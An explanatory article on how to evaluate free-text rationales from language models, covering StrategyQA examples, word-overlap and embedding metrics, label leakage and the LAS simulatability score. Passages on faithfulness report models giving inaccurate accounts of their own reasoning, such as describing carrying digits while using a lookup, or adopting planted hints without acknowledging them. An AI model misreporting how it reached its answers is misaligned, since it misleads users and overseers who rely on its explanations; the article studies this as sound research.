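# How to evaluate free-text rationales from language models when there is no single correct rationale

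## What a free-text rationale is and why there is no answer key for it

A free-text rationale, also called a natural language explanation, is a few sentences that a language model writes to give reasons for its answer to a question. Unlike a highlight, which only marks words already in the input, it can bring in facts that aren't in the question. Rationales are useful in practice because people who use a model for something like fact-checking care how it reached its verdict, which helps them decide whether to rely on it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

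Checking the answer is comparatively easy, because the evaluator can compare it with a correct answer that somebody has written down. The rationale has no such key, so every evaluation method has to use a substitute.

### One question, four rationales

"Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?" is a question from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, designed so that answering takes several facts which the question does not name. The recorded answer is yes, or "True" in the data. Each question comes with the facts that its author had in mind. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, a paper about rationales that give the answer away, joined those facts into one rationale and built three others to set beside it. The first version of the paper, *RoRa* (2024), has them in this wording:

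| Name | Text |
|---|---|
| Gold | Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses. |
| Vacuous | Chuck Norris could ride a horse. |
| Leaky | The answer is True. |
| Gold plus leak | The three gold sentences, followed by "The answer is True." |

The "gold" rationale is called that only because it came with the dataset, not because it is a model explanation. Jiang and colleagues note that its joined facts contain what a reader needs but do not spell out the steps. The sentence about the size of horses, for example, helps only a reader who adds that a mount has to be big enough to carry its rider. The vacuous rationale just rewords the question and its answer as a statement, and the leaky one only names the label. Gold plus leak gives the same reasons as gold, so on Jiang and colleagues' view a sound metric should score those two about equally and well above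 the others, but several established metrics do not.

### Why nobody can write the key

Free-text rationales have no answer key partly because many lines of reasoning can justify the same answer. Another writer might have defended "yes" by saying that horses carry loads heavier than one man, or that film actors often ride horses. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have many valid strategies and that a single strategy can be worded in many ways.

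They also measured how much people's reasoning differs. Two workers each broke the same 50 questions into steps, and 44 of the 50 pairs followed the same reasoning path, while 5 took different ones. The task normally showed workers the question author's facts as guidance, which probably increased their agreement. Experts also answered 100 questions and explained their reasoning, with the option of looking up the recorded steps, and their explanations matched the recorded strategy 86% of the time. Workers differed more over evidence. When they picked Wikipedia paragraphs to support a given step, the average overlap between two workers' choices was 0.43, where 1 means identical sets. Agreement was highest on the answers themselves, with experts who reviewed 100 of them agreeing with the recorded yes or no in 94 cases and disagreeing in 2.

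The other obstacle is that the text a model writes about its answer does not show the computation that produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, used to add 36 and 59. Some of those features worked like a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", and others did calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is correct, but the description leaves out the lookup. Rereading it would not have revealed the omission, which the researchers found because they could inspect the model's internals.

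Collecting more human rationales would ease only the problem of variety. If a dataset held fifty for each question instead of one, a model's rationale would be more likely to match one of them, and an evaluator would less often mark down a good reason for being unusual. But the people writing those rationales don't know how the model arrived at its answer, so they explain why a person would accept it. In the addition case, most of them would presumably describe carrying the one, and the model's inaccurate account of itself would match theirs closely.

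Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation reflects the model's process, because anyone who already understood the process would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect correct explanations to grade against.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations and attached to a classifier. The training encourages plausible explanations but does not guarantee that they are faithful. They think high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst case. For example, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying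 explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They also doubt that any explanation could be completely faithful, since explanations simplify, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

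It is tempting to think that the difficulty disappears if the model writes its reasons before it answers. Sun sets out the two orders formally. Write x for the input, ŷ for the model's answer and r for the rationale. A post-hoc rationale comes after the answer and depends on it:

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then r ~ p(r | x, ŷ).

A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model generates the answer with that text in view:

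r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r).

Unlike a rationale written after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer. But it may not do so, and it may leave out other things that did. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 and 12. A model may miscalculate the hypotenuse as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides a few lines later and reach the correct perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would have used 16 and got a different result.

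Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues planted an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Even so, the figures make it hard to treat a chain of thought as a transcript of the model's reasoning.

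### Four questions a metric might answer

Since no key exists, a metric has to settle for some more specific question about the rationale. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Does the rationale support the label?
2. Does it add information beyond the question and the label?
3. Are its statements true, and does the answer follow from them?
4. Is it what moved the model?

The vacuous and leaky rationales for the horse question support "yes" as strongly as any text could, but they add no new information. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) bases its metric on this difference between supporting a label and supplying new information for it. Jiang and colleagues also separated the two, instructing human annotators to decide whether a rationale justified the given answer and, only if it did, how much it added beyond restating the question and the answer.

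Neither group tested whether rationales were true. Jiang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore the possibility that the answer was wrong, and they say that their metric does not address factuality. Chen and colleagues point out that their score can be positive for a rationale that defends an incorrect label, if it supports that label with something new. The rationale "Everybody on earth rides a horse daily, so Chuck Norris could ride one" supports the label, adds a claim and is logically valid, but the claim is false.

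StrategyQA asks whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, two baseball teams, and records the answer as "True". One model-written rationale in Jiang and colleagues' appendix gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, places the teams in Los Angeles and Chicago, and concludes "yes". The rationale adds plenty of new information, but its facts point to "no", because the two cities are roughly 2,800 km apart. GPT-3.5, given the same question and answer, declined to justify the answer, saying that the wall is in China, which is true but doesn't support the label.

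A rationale can also be a good argument for an answer without describing why the model gave that answer. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that questions beginning with "could" usually have the answer yes. It answers "yes" to the horse question for that reason and then writes out the gold facts. This rationale is true, adds information and supports the label, but it played no part in the decision. The rationale "questions beginning with 'could' usually have the answer yes" would have been faithful, but a very poor argument for the answer.

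Barez and colleagues allow for such cases. They include soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among their conditions for a faithful chain of thought, but do not strictly require it, because a model can reason badly. Their other conditions concern what causes the answer. Each step should matter, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, and the text should disclose every critical factor.

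A reader's judgement of plausibility, or how convincing a rationale is, tends to mix three of the four questions: whether the rationale supports the label, whether it adds something, and whether it is true. This is because the reader can see the first two and can often check the third, but cannot see what led the model to its label.

### Which label the rationale is for

"Supports the label" is ambiguous when the model is wrong, because "the label" could mean the gold label, which is the dataset's answer, or the predicted label, which is the model's. Suppose a model answers "no" to the horse question and writes that horses are too tall for people to mount. This rationale is false, but it supports the predicted label, so it seems to fail only when judged against the gold label.

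In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show how the confusion can distort a score. If the gold label is A and the model predicts B, a comparison with the human explanation will reward a rationale that argues for A, even though the model answered B. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude gold labels from any test of faithfulness because an explanation method should work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. Gold labels are useful for a separate question, whether a rationale helps someone reach the correct answer.

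### Stating the answer, entailing it and giving evidence for it

Label leakage occurs when a rationale states or paraphrases the label, so that a reader can name the answer without using any reason. Leakage is hard to separate from good explanation because a text can point to an answer in several ways. "The answer is True" states the label. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" doesn't mention the label but entails it, because if the sentence is true, the answer has to be yes. "Most healthy adults can learn to ride" gives evidence that makes "yes" more likely without settling it.

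A circular restatement and a complete proof both entail the answer, so a metric that penalised every rationale that entails the answer would penalise the best rationales along with the circular ones. For example, the gold facts entail the answer if "people can ride horses" means that every person can, but they support it with reasons rather than restating it.

Hase and colleagues count a rationale as leaking if a trained model can predict the label from the rationale alone, without the question. By that standard, about 85% of the human explanations in one common dataset leak, and about 97% in another. The test does not distinguish rationales that restate the answer from those that give evidence strong enough to identify it. Hase and colleagues say that leakage does not make an explanation bad, and they care about whether the rest of its content informs the reader.

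### The datasets

Four collections of human-written rationales supply most of the experiments in this field, and they differ in what their "gold" text looks like.

e-SNLI, the dataset with the 97% figure, adds free-form explanations to a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. "A dog running in the surf", for example, entails "A dog is at the beach".

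CoS-E, the dataset with the 85% figure, contains human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The version that Chen and colleagues used has five options per question. The explanations vary in quality. For example, Hase and colleagues reproduce a question about when people buy more products. The correct option is "economic boom", but the entire human explanation is "being able to use", which is copied from a wrong option.

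ECQA also covers CommonsenseQA, with longer rationales that researchers generally rate above those of CoS-E. These rationales can also include arguments against the rejected options. In an example from Jiang and colleagues about a town known for disco, the gold rationale rules out Germany because it is a country, not a town. It also contains the sentence "The town Rio de Janeiro is known for disco", which matches the vacuous rationale almost word for word.

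StrategyQA has 2,780 questions. Each comes with the author's facts, a breakdown into steps, and Wikipedia paragraphs that serve as evidence for the steps. Every question has the same two possible labels, whereas each CommonsenseQA question has its own options. In StrategyQA, "The answer is True" therefore identifies the label even for a reader who has never seen the question.

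## Comparing a rationale with what a human wrote

Even when there is no single correct rationale, evaluators can treat the human-written "gold" rationale as the correct answer and score a model's rationale by how closely it resembles that text. This takes almost no effort, and for years it was the default. When Hase and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2020, nearly every method for generating explanations had been reported with a similarity score, most often BLEU.

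### How word overlap works

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of n-grams in the model's text that also occur in the reference text, here the gold rationale. Repeating a word more often than the reference does earns no extra credit. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

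BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the model's text is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the model's text and r is the number in the reference. Most papers multiply the BLEU score by 100. ROUGE, a family of scores from text summarisation, uses similar counts. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

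The gold rationale for the Chuck Norris question has 14 words: "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." Two other 14-word rationales score as follows against it, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Rationale | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses regularly carry loads heavier than one man, and actors often learn to ride. | 3/14 | 0/13 | 0/12 | 0/11 | 0 |
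| Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People cannot ride horses. | 13/14 | 11/13 | 9/12 | 8/11 | 81 |

The first rationale gives two decent reasons for "yes", but shares only "horses", "than" and "ride" with the gold text. (Some versions of BLEU replace the zeros with small numbers, and a common way of doing this raises the score to just under 4.) The second rationale argues for "no", and its false claim reduces its overlap with the gold text by one word in fourteen.

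BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning. A language model assigns each word or piece of a word an embedding, which is a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) describes BERTScore as comparing two texts by the cosine similarity of these embeddings. Precision P is the average similarity between each word in the generated text and the closest word in the reference. Recall R is the average similarity between each word in the reference and the closest word in the generated text. The usual score is 2PR/(P + R).

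This mostly solves the problem of paraphrase, since "a person is able to sit on a horse" can now earn credit for resembling "people can ride horses". But a rationale about actors learning to ride is not a paraphrase of one about the size of horses, and it would be wrong for a metric to treat the two as equivalent. Negation is still a problem, because "can" and "cannot" occur in similar contexts and changing one word has little effect on an average. BLEURT, another common score, is a model trained to predict people's ratings of translations. It can learn that some differences matter more than others, but it still compares a text with a reference.

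### Why a human annotator scored only 22.51

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected three human explanations for every validation and test item and used BLEU to score the third against the first two. The human explanations scored 22.51. The paper's own model, which predicted a label and then wrote an explanation for it, scored 22.40 against the same two references.

Human grading showed that the model explained much less well than people did, although the two had similar scores. Camburu and colleagues graded the model's explanations for the first 100 test items by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. Among the 80 items the model labeled correctly, they judged 34.68% of the explanations correct. In a separate sample of 1,000 human explanations, they found an error rate of 9.62%. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for this task and relied on human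 grading instead.

BLEU ranked the three main models in the right order. A model that wrote its explanation before choosing a label scored 24.14, with 49.8% of its explanations correct, and a version with an attention mechanism scored 27.58, with 64.27% correct. But the attention model scored five BLEU points higher than the human annotator, even though over a third of its explanations were wrong.

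Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, offer a likely reason for such results. They fine-tuned T5, a text-to-text language model from Google, to write explanations, and its largest version outscored human-written explanations on all four datasets. They doubted that its explanations were better and suspected that it had learned incidental features of the gold texts. Training on half a million examples encourages a model to imitate a dataset's stock phrases, which a person writing a fresh explanation has no reason to do.

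Even the software used to compute BLEU can change the score. Narang and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 33.7 on e-SNLI. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, rescored the same model's explanations with a different implementation and got 29.01.

### The quality of the gold text

Human-written references also have faults. Many e-SNLI workers filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and Camburu and colleagues had to collect new explanations for 11% of the dataset. In their final count, the error rate was 19.55% for entailment pairs, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. Workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons for an entailment, or repeated the sentence.

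For the CoS-E dataset, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected one human explanation per question, with automatic checks to block very short answers and copies of the question. Their model's best BLEU score was 4.1, compared with 0.8 for a language model without fine-tuning. They took the low scores as a sign that people and models explain things in very different ways.

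They also tried a test that needed no reference. For 400 examples, they showed workers an explanation without its question and asked them to pick the answer. Workers picked the intended answer 52% of the time from human explanations and 42% of the time from the model's. A rationale that only names the answer would do very well on this test, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the reasons.

Narang and colleagues wrote some CoS-E explanations themselves and scored them against the gold ones. Their explanations scored 0.51, while their model's scored 5.17. They found that this was largely because of the gold text. One question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", but the gold explanation is "health complications". Another question, whose answer is "cooties", has the gold explanation "american horror comedy film directed".

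They then asked five raters to judge each of 100 explanations per dataset, and counted an explanation as good if most of the raters said it supported the label. On CoS-E, 16% of the gold explanations passed, compared with 30% of the model's. On e-SNLI, 78% of the gold explanations and 90% of the model's passed. Hase and colleagues report that about 20% of the explanations in version 1.1 of CoS-E come from a small set of duplicates that have nothing to do with the question. A high BLEU score against CoS-E's gold explanations is therefore weak evidence that a rationale is good.

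### Do the scores agree with people's ratings?

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) collected explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain events depend on one another. They found that BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with people's ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. For explanations of implicit hate speech, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports Spearman correlations with informativeness of 0.34 for BERTScore and 0.5 for BLEURT. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two measures rank everything identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

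Kayser and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study in *e-ViL*, using 3,566 explanations from four models that answer questions about images. Up to three raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer. Of the three datasets, VQA-X asks fairly simple questions about pictures, e-SNLI-VE replaces the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair with a photograph, and VCR asks about film scenes that take some common sense to interpret. METEOR is an overlap score that also accepts synonyms.

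| Metric | All three | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| BLEURT | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Even the best overall correlations, about 0.29, are low. BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings on VCR. Kayser and colleagues suggest this is because VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, which leaves more ways to explain the same thing. Embeddings help only a little, and METEOR, which doesn't use them, does about as well as BERTScore, which does.

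A metric that is poor at ranking single explanations might still be good at ranking whole models, since errors can average out. Schuff and colleagues tested this on e-SNLI. For 100 sentence pairs, they collected five ratings of each gold explanation and of each explanation from seven models. The largest gaps between models were 10.17 points on BLEU and 0.31 on BLEURT, but none of the largest gaps came with a significant difference in people's ratings of the labels or the explanations. The gold explanations ranked in the lower half on every question.

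Despite these results, BLEU may still be useful for comparing models. Schuff and colleagues found two significant differences between pairs of models in explanation correctness, and in both cases the preferred model also had the higher BLEU score. A study of 100 items can also miss real differences. But it is hard to justify claiming progress from a gain of two or three BLEU points when readers may not notice a gap of ten.

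### People give different reasons, and different labels

Cleaning up the references would not solve the main problem, which is that even a good reference is only one of several good explanations. Kayser and colleagues give the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" Someone could answer "yes" because she has a big smile, or because her team has just scored a goal. These two reasons share almost no content.

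The instructions for e-SNLI make this kind of variation almost certain. For neutral and contradictory pairs, Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to give every relevant element but accepted an explanation that gave only one. In the first sentence of one pair from Schuff and colleagues, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the second, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One model wrote "Happy people are not angry people." Another wrote that the man cannot play the accordion and perform a mime act at the same time. Both explanations identify a real conflict, but they have no words in common.

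People also disagree about the labels. When three members of Kayser's team labelled 100 pairs from e-SNLI-VE, all three agreed on only 54. Three members of Hase's team tried to predict the human labels for a sample of questions, and matched 70% on e-SNLI's sentence pairs and 72% on CommonsenseQA, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Hase and colleagues cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that repeated annotation of such tasks can produce a spread of labels rather than a consensus.

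Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness, and none of these figures separates mistakes from legitimate readings. Still, if a reader has a sound reason for choosing "neutral" where the dataset has "contradiction", the gold rationale will be an argument for "contradiction", so a model that gave the reader's reasoning would probably score badly.

### Would more references help?

BLEU can use several references, and it counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in at least one of them. If somebody added a gold rationale about horses carrying heavy loads, the first rationale in the example above would score much better.

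But the second rationale would still score 81 with the extra reference. More references can only add matches, so they can raise a good rationale's score but not lower a bad one's. They also let a model get credit for combining phrases from explanations that do not belong together.

It is also unclear how many references would be enough. Camburu and colleagues' human annotator had two references to match and still scored only 22.51 BLEU. Scores with different numbers of references are not comparable, which is presumably why *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) considers both two-reference and three-reference BLEU on e-SNLI. A large set of references would make sense for questions with only a handful of possible reasons, but commonsense questions rarely have so few.

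### When the model gave a different answer

Even if the references included every good reason for the gold label in every possible wording, Hase and colleagues' objection would still apply, because the references support the gold label when the model chose another label. A model that answers "no" to the horse question and then writes "People can ride horses" would get a high score, although its rationale contradicts its answer.

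The smaller of Narang and colleagues' two models answered 59.4% of the CoS-E questions correctly, so for about four questions in ten the gold explanation supported an answer that the model had not given. For the larger model, this happened on about one question in six.

Researchers can restrict the comparison to questions that the model got right, as Kayser and colleagues did when they collected their ratings. This avoids comparing a rationale for a wrong answer with a human rationale for the right one, but it leaves out the wrong answers, which are often the ones a user most wants explained. Researchers could also collect human arguments for every possible label and compare the model's rationale with the arguments for the label it chose. That would be a fairer test of whether the rationale supports the answer, though even a perfect match would not show why the model chose that answer. Hase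 and colleagues found no correlation between BLEU and their measure of how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer.

### Where the comparison is still reasonable

Similarity scores are most useful when a wrong verdict does little harm. Rajani and colleagues used BLEU, along with a measure of how well the model predicted the next word, to decide which version of their model to keep during training. Kayser and colleagues chose their training settings with a mixture of BERTScore and overlap scores, because human ratings of every variant would have cost too much. They then used human ratings for the most important results.

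Comparing a rationale with a reference also makes more sense when few other answers would be correct. In *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries*, the reference is a short description of the subtopic a document covers. A generated description that has nothing in common with the reference is probably wrong, which is not true of an explanation of why a girl is happy.

Using these scores to measure plausibility is riskier. Sun still does this in 2026, reporting BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, to indicate how plausible users would find explanations. The scores show which system's explanations are closer to the human ones, but with correlations as low as those in Kayser and colleagues' study, they are weak evidence of what users would find convincing. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) recommends that all work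 on such explanations include some human evaluation, even if people rate only a sample.

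## Measuring whether a rationale helps an observer predict the answer

Another approach is to show the rationale to an observer and check whether it helps them predict the model's answer. The observer, or simulator, can be a person or a second model. Unlike a comparison with human text, this method takes the model's answer into account and needs no gold rationale. A rationale about the size of horses and one about the loads they carry could both do well on the Chuck Norris question if each led the simulator to the model's answer.

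Hase and colleagues turned this idea into a score for free-text rationales, which they called leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS.

### How LAS works

A straightforward measure is how often the simulator predicts the model's answer when given both the question and the rationale. Hase and colleagues object that the simulator can succeed without using the reasons, because it might have predicted the answer from the question alone or the rationale might simply state the answer.

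LAS therefore uses three predictions for each item: one from the question x alone, one from the rationale r alone, and one from both. Write s = 1 if a prediction matches the model's answer and s = 0 if it does not. The gain for item i is

gᵢ = s(xᵢ, rᵢ) − s(xᵢ)

The gain is 1 if the rationale turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. An item counts as leaking if the simulator got the answer from the rationale alone, so that s(rᵢ) = 1. With n₁ leaking items and n₀ non-leaking ones, the score is

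LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × the sum of gᵢ over the leaking items

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × the sum of gᵢ over the non-leaking items

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Each group gets half the weight, however many items it has. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, as their simulator and trained it on the explained model's answers. During training, they randomly hid either the question or the rationale so that one simulator could predict answers from the question, the rationale, or both. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on rationales and did worse on questions alone than a model trained only on questions. That would have made the rationales look more helpful than they were.

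### A worked example

Suppose 90 rationales out of 100 leak and 10 do not:

| Group | Items | Correct from question | Correct from question and rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 80% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 60% | 50% | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 78% | 95% | +0.17 |

The plain average gain is 0.17, but LAS is (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05. Most of the apparent benefit came from rationales that gave away the answer, while the others made the simulator's predictions slightly less accurate.

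The drawback of equal weighting is that each non-leaking item here counts as much as nine leaking ones. If the simulator got one more of the ten non-leaking items wrong, LAS would fall to zero, while the plain gain would only fall to 0.16.

The adjustment also doesn't stop LAS from rewarding rationales that merely restate the answer. In the leaking group, the simulator was already right 80% of the time, so the rationales could add at most 20 points, and they added all 20. Writing "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no" under each of those 90 questions, to match the model's answer, would have earned the same 20 points. LAS limits the leaking items to half of the score, but within that half a bare restatement earns as much as a real reason. Chen and colleagues found that vacuous rationales scored high on LAS.

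### When every rationale leaks

If all the rationales leak, n₀ is zero, so LAS₀ is zero divided by zero and LAS is undefined. *RoRa* reports this outcome for the leaky and gold-plus-leak versions of the StrategyQA rationales, all of which contain a sentence naming the label. An evaluator could use LAS₁ alone, but that would be the same as the unadjusted gain. LAS is also undefined if no rationale leaks, because LAS₁ is then zero divided by zero.

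The score becomes unreliable well before it becomes undefined. Human explanations on e-SNLI leak about 97% of the time, so the roughly 300 non-leaking items among the 9,824 test items determine half of the score. For one model's explanations, Hase and colleagues report a LAS of 4.34 with a margin of error of 4.12 on the test items, and 2.70 with a margin of 8.59 on the development items. They note that the margins widen when the non-leaking group is very small.

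*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage may override the equal weighting of the leaking and non-leaking groups. The weights stay at one half each, but the average for the non-leaking group becomes less reliable because it rests on a few items that may well be unusual.

### The original results

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four systems built on T5. The systems differed in whether the answering model wrote its own explanation or read one from a separate model, and in whether the explanation was conditioned on an answer. In the system where a separate model conditioned on answers, that model wrote one explanation for each option, and the answering model read them and chose an option.

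The table gives LAS in percentage points, followed by the simulator's accuracy when given both the question and the explanation. The CommonsenseQA results use version 1.0 of CoS-E, which has three options per question.

| Source of explanations | CommonsenseQA: LAS | Accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 14.73 | 90.11 | 4.31 | 98.36 |
| Separate model, given an answer | 10.32 | 88.53 | 6.74 | 99.84 |
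| Same model, given its answer | −1.31 | 92.31 | 4.34 | 99.97 |
| Separate model, question only | 3.76 | 82.21 | 0.55 | 93.87 |
| Same model, question only | −7.07 | 81.05 | −15.83 | 93.72 |

Human explanations had the highest LAS on CommonsenseQA, but the simulator was most accurate with explanations from a model whose LAS was slightly negative. For the human explanations, the simulator was predicting the human label. Scores were lower on e-SNLI, but the task was easier and left the simulator less room to improve, so the lower scores do not mean that the explanations are worse. Hase and colleagues caution against comparing scores across datasets.

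Explanations written with reference to an answer scored higher than those written without one. In the lowest-scoring system, the explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. This is unsurprising, since an explanation written without reference to the chosen answer can easily support a different one.

BLEU would not have shown most of these differences. On e-SNLI, the four systems' BLEU scores were all between 19.41 and 20.94, while their LAS scores differed by more than 22 points.

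They also concluded that their best system scored roughly as well as humans on LAS. The e-SNLI results support this, but on CommonsenseQA the human explanations scored higher in each of three training runs. Some scores varied a lot between runs. The worst e-SNLI score, −15.83, rose to −5.55 and −4.66 in the other two. Replacing the T5-Base simulator with RoBERTa-Large lowered the human score on e-SNLI from 4.31 to −1.09, with a margin of error of 2.69, so human explanations gave that simulator no detectable help.

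### Checking the simulator against people

Three of the paper's authors took the simulator's role on 600 items, giving 1,800 responses in total. For each item, one person saw only the question, another saw only the explanation and the third saw both. Their judgements had a rank correlation with T5's of 0.53 for leakage, but only 0.29 for the gain on each item.

Most disagreements arose when an explanation affected T5 but not the human readers. Among the 159 items where the explanation had helped T5, it helped the readers in 50 and made no difference to them in 104, often because a person could already guess the answer from the question. Likewise, most explanations that confused T5 did not confuse people. People were also better at predicting human answers and models at predicting model answers, by about 13 percentage points on average.

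Hase and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 according to how well they supported the given answer. They excluded workers who gave high ratings to explanations that plainly contradicted the answer, which left 902 responses. The ratings did not follow LAS. Among leaking CommonsenseQA explanations, for example, those with gains of −1, 0 and 1 had average ratings of 2.39, 2.65 and 2.58, respectively.

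The best predictor of the ratings was whether T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that leaked the answer this way had an average rating of 2.58 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 2.44 for the rest, and 3.21 on e-SNLI, compared with 3.02. These gaps are small, but the association was statistically significant on both datasets.

This may be because people like being told the answer. But workers had instructions to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer, so it may instead be because good explanations tend to point clearly to one answer. We can't tell which from the ratings.

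Later papers have overstated this evidence. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) cite Hase and colleagues for a moderate to high correlation with scores from both experts and crowd workers. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) chose LAS because it "highly correlates with human judgment". The crowd ratings correlated with some of the simulator's predictions, mainly those it made from the explanation alone, but not with LAS itself.

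### Leakage or a good argument?

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault, but their test does not distinguish a restated answer from a good argument. One question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and a model explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." This explanation leaks the answer and adds almost nothing to the question and the answer. In another item, the first sentence describes a girl running and the second says that a boy runs into a wall. The explanation, "A girl is not a boy", also leaks the answer, but it gives the reason the sentences contradict each other. The marathon explanation got a gain of 1 because T5 had failed on the question alone, while the other got 0 because T5 was already right without it.

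In the third example, the human explanation for the answer "new york city" reads "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." T5 marked this explanation as leaking, apparently because it names the right option, even though it seems to argue against that answer. The human reader did not mark it as leaking.

Wiegreffe and colleagues made nearly the same measurement but described it more favorably, as a test of sufficiency. A rationale is sufficient if it contains enough to reach the answer without the rest of the input. They trained a model to choose the label from a human rationale without the question, though for CoS-E it also saw the answer options. The model was right 97.67% of the time on e-SNLI and 84.84% of the time on version 1.0 of CoS-E, almost exactly the leakage rates that Hase and colleagues report. Some systems require sufficiency by design because their answering component sees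 only the rationale.

The same number can therefore be evidence either that rationales give the answer away or that they are complete. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the e-SNLI instructions asked workers for self-contained explanations, which probably accounts for part of the 97%. Stock phrasing must account for some of the rest. Anyone who knows the three labels can tell that "You can not infer they are at church" goes with "neutral", whatever the premise was.

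The test also depends on how capable the simulator is. A person who saw only the three gold facts about Chuck Norris and horses could probably work out the question and answer it. A weak model might not, and the same rationale would then count as non-leaking. In the 600-item check, the human readers guessed the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking. A better simulator would presumably move many good rationales into the leaking group, leaving fewer items in the non-leaking group, which supplies half of the score.

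*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) avoids this classification by withholding explanations at test time, so they cannot give away the answers. A student model learns from a teacher model's explanations during training, then has to predict the teacher's answers to new questions. The score measures how useful a set of explanations is for teaching, but it cannot identify a single bad one.

### Using the correct answer instead

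Rationale Quality, or RQ, is Wiegreffe and colleagues' variant of simulatability. It replaces the model's answer with the gold label and does not separate leaking rationales:

RQ = accuracy on gold labels from question and rationale − accuracy on gold labels from question alone

The reason for this choice was practical. The experiments added noise to a model's input, and with heavy noise the model produced strings such as "a indigestion: a indigestion:" instead of an answer, so an observer had no answer to predict.

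The change matters whenever the model is wrong. For example, if a model answers "no" to the horse question and its rationale changes a simulator's prediction from "yes" to "no", the item's gain is 1 under LAS but −1 under RQ, because the rationale led the simulator away from the correct answer.

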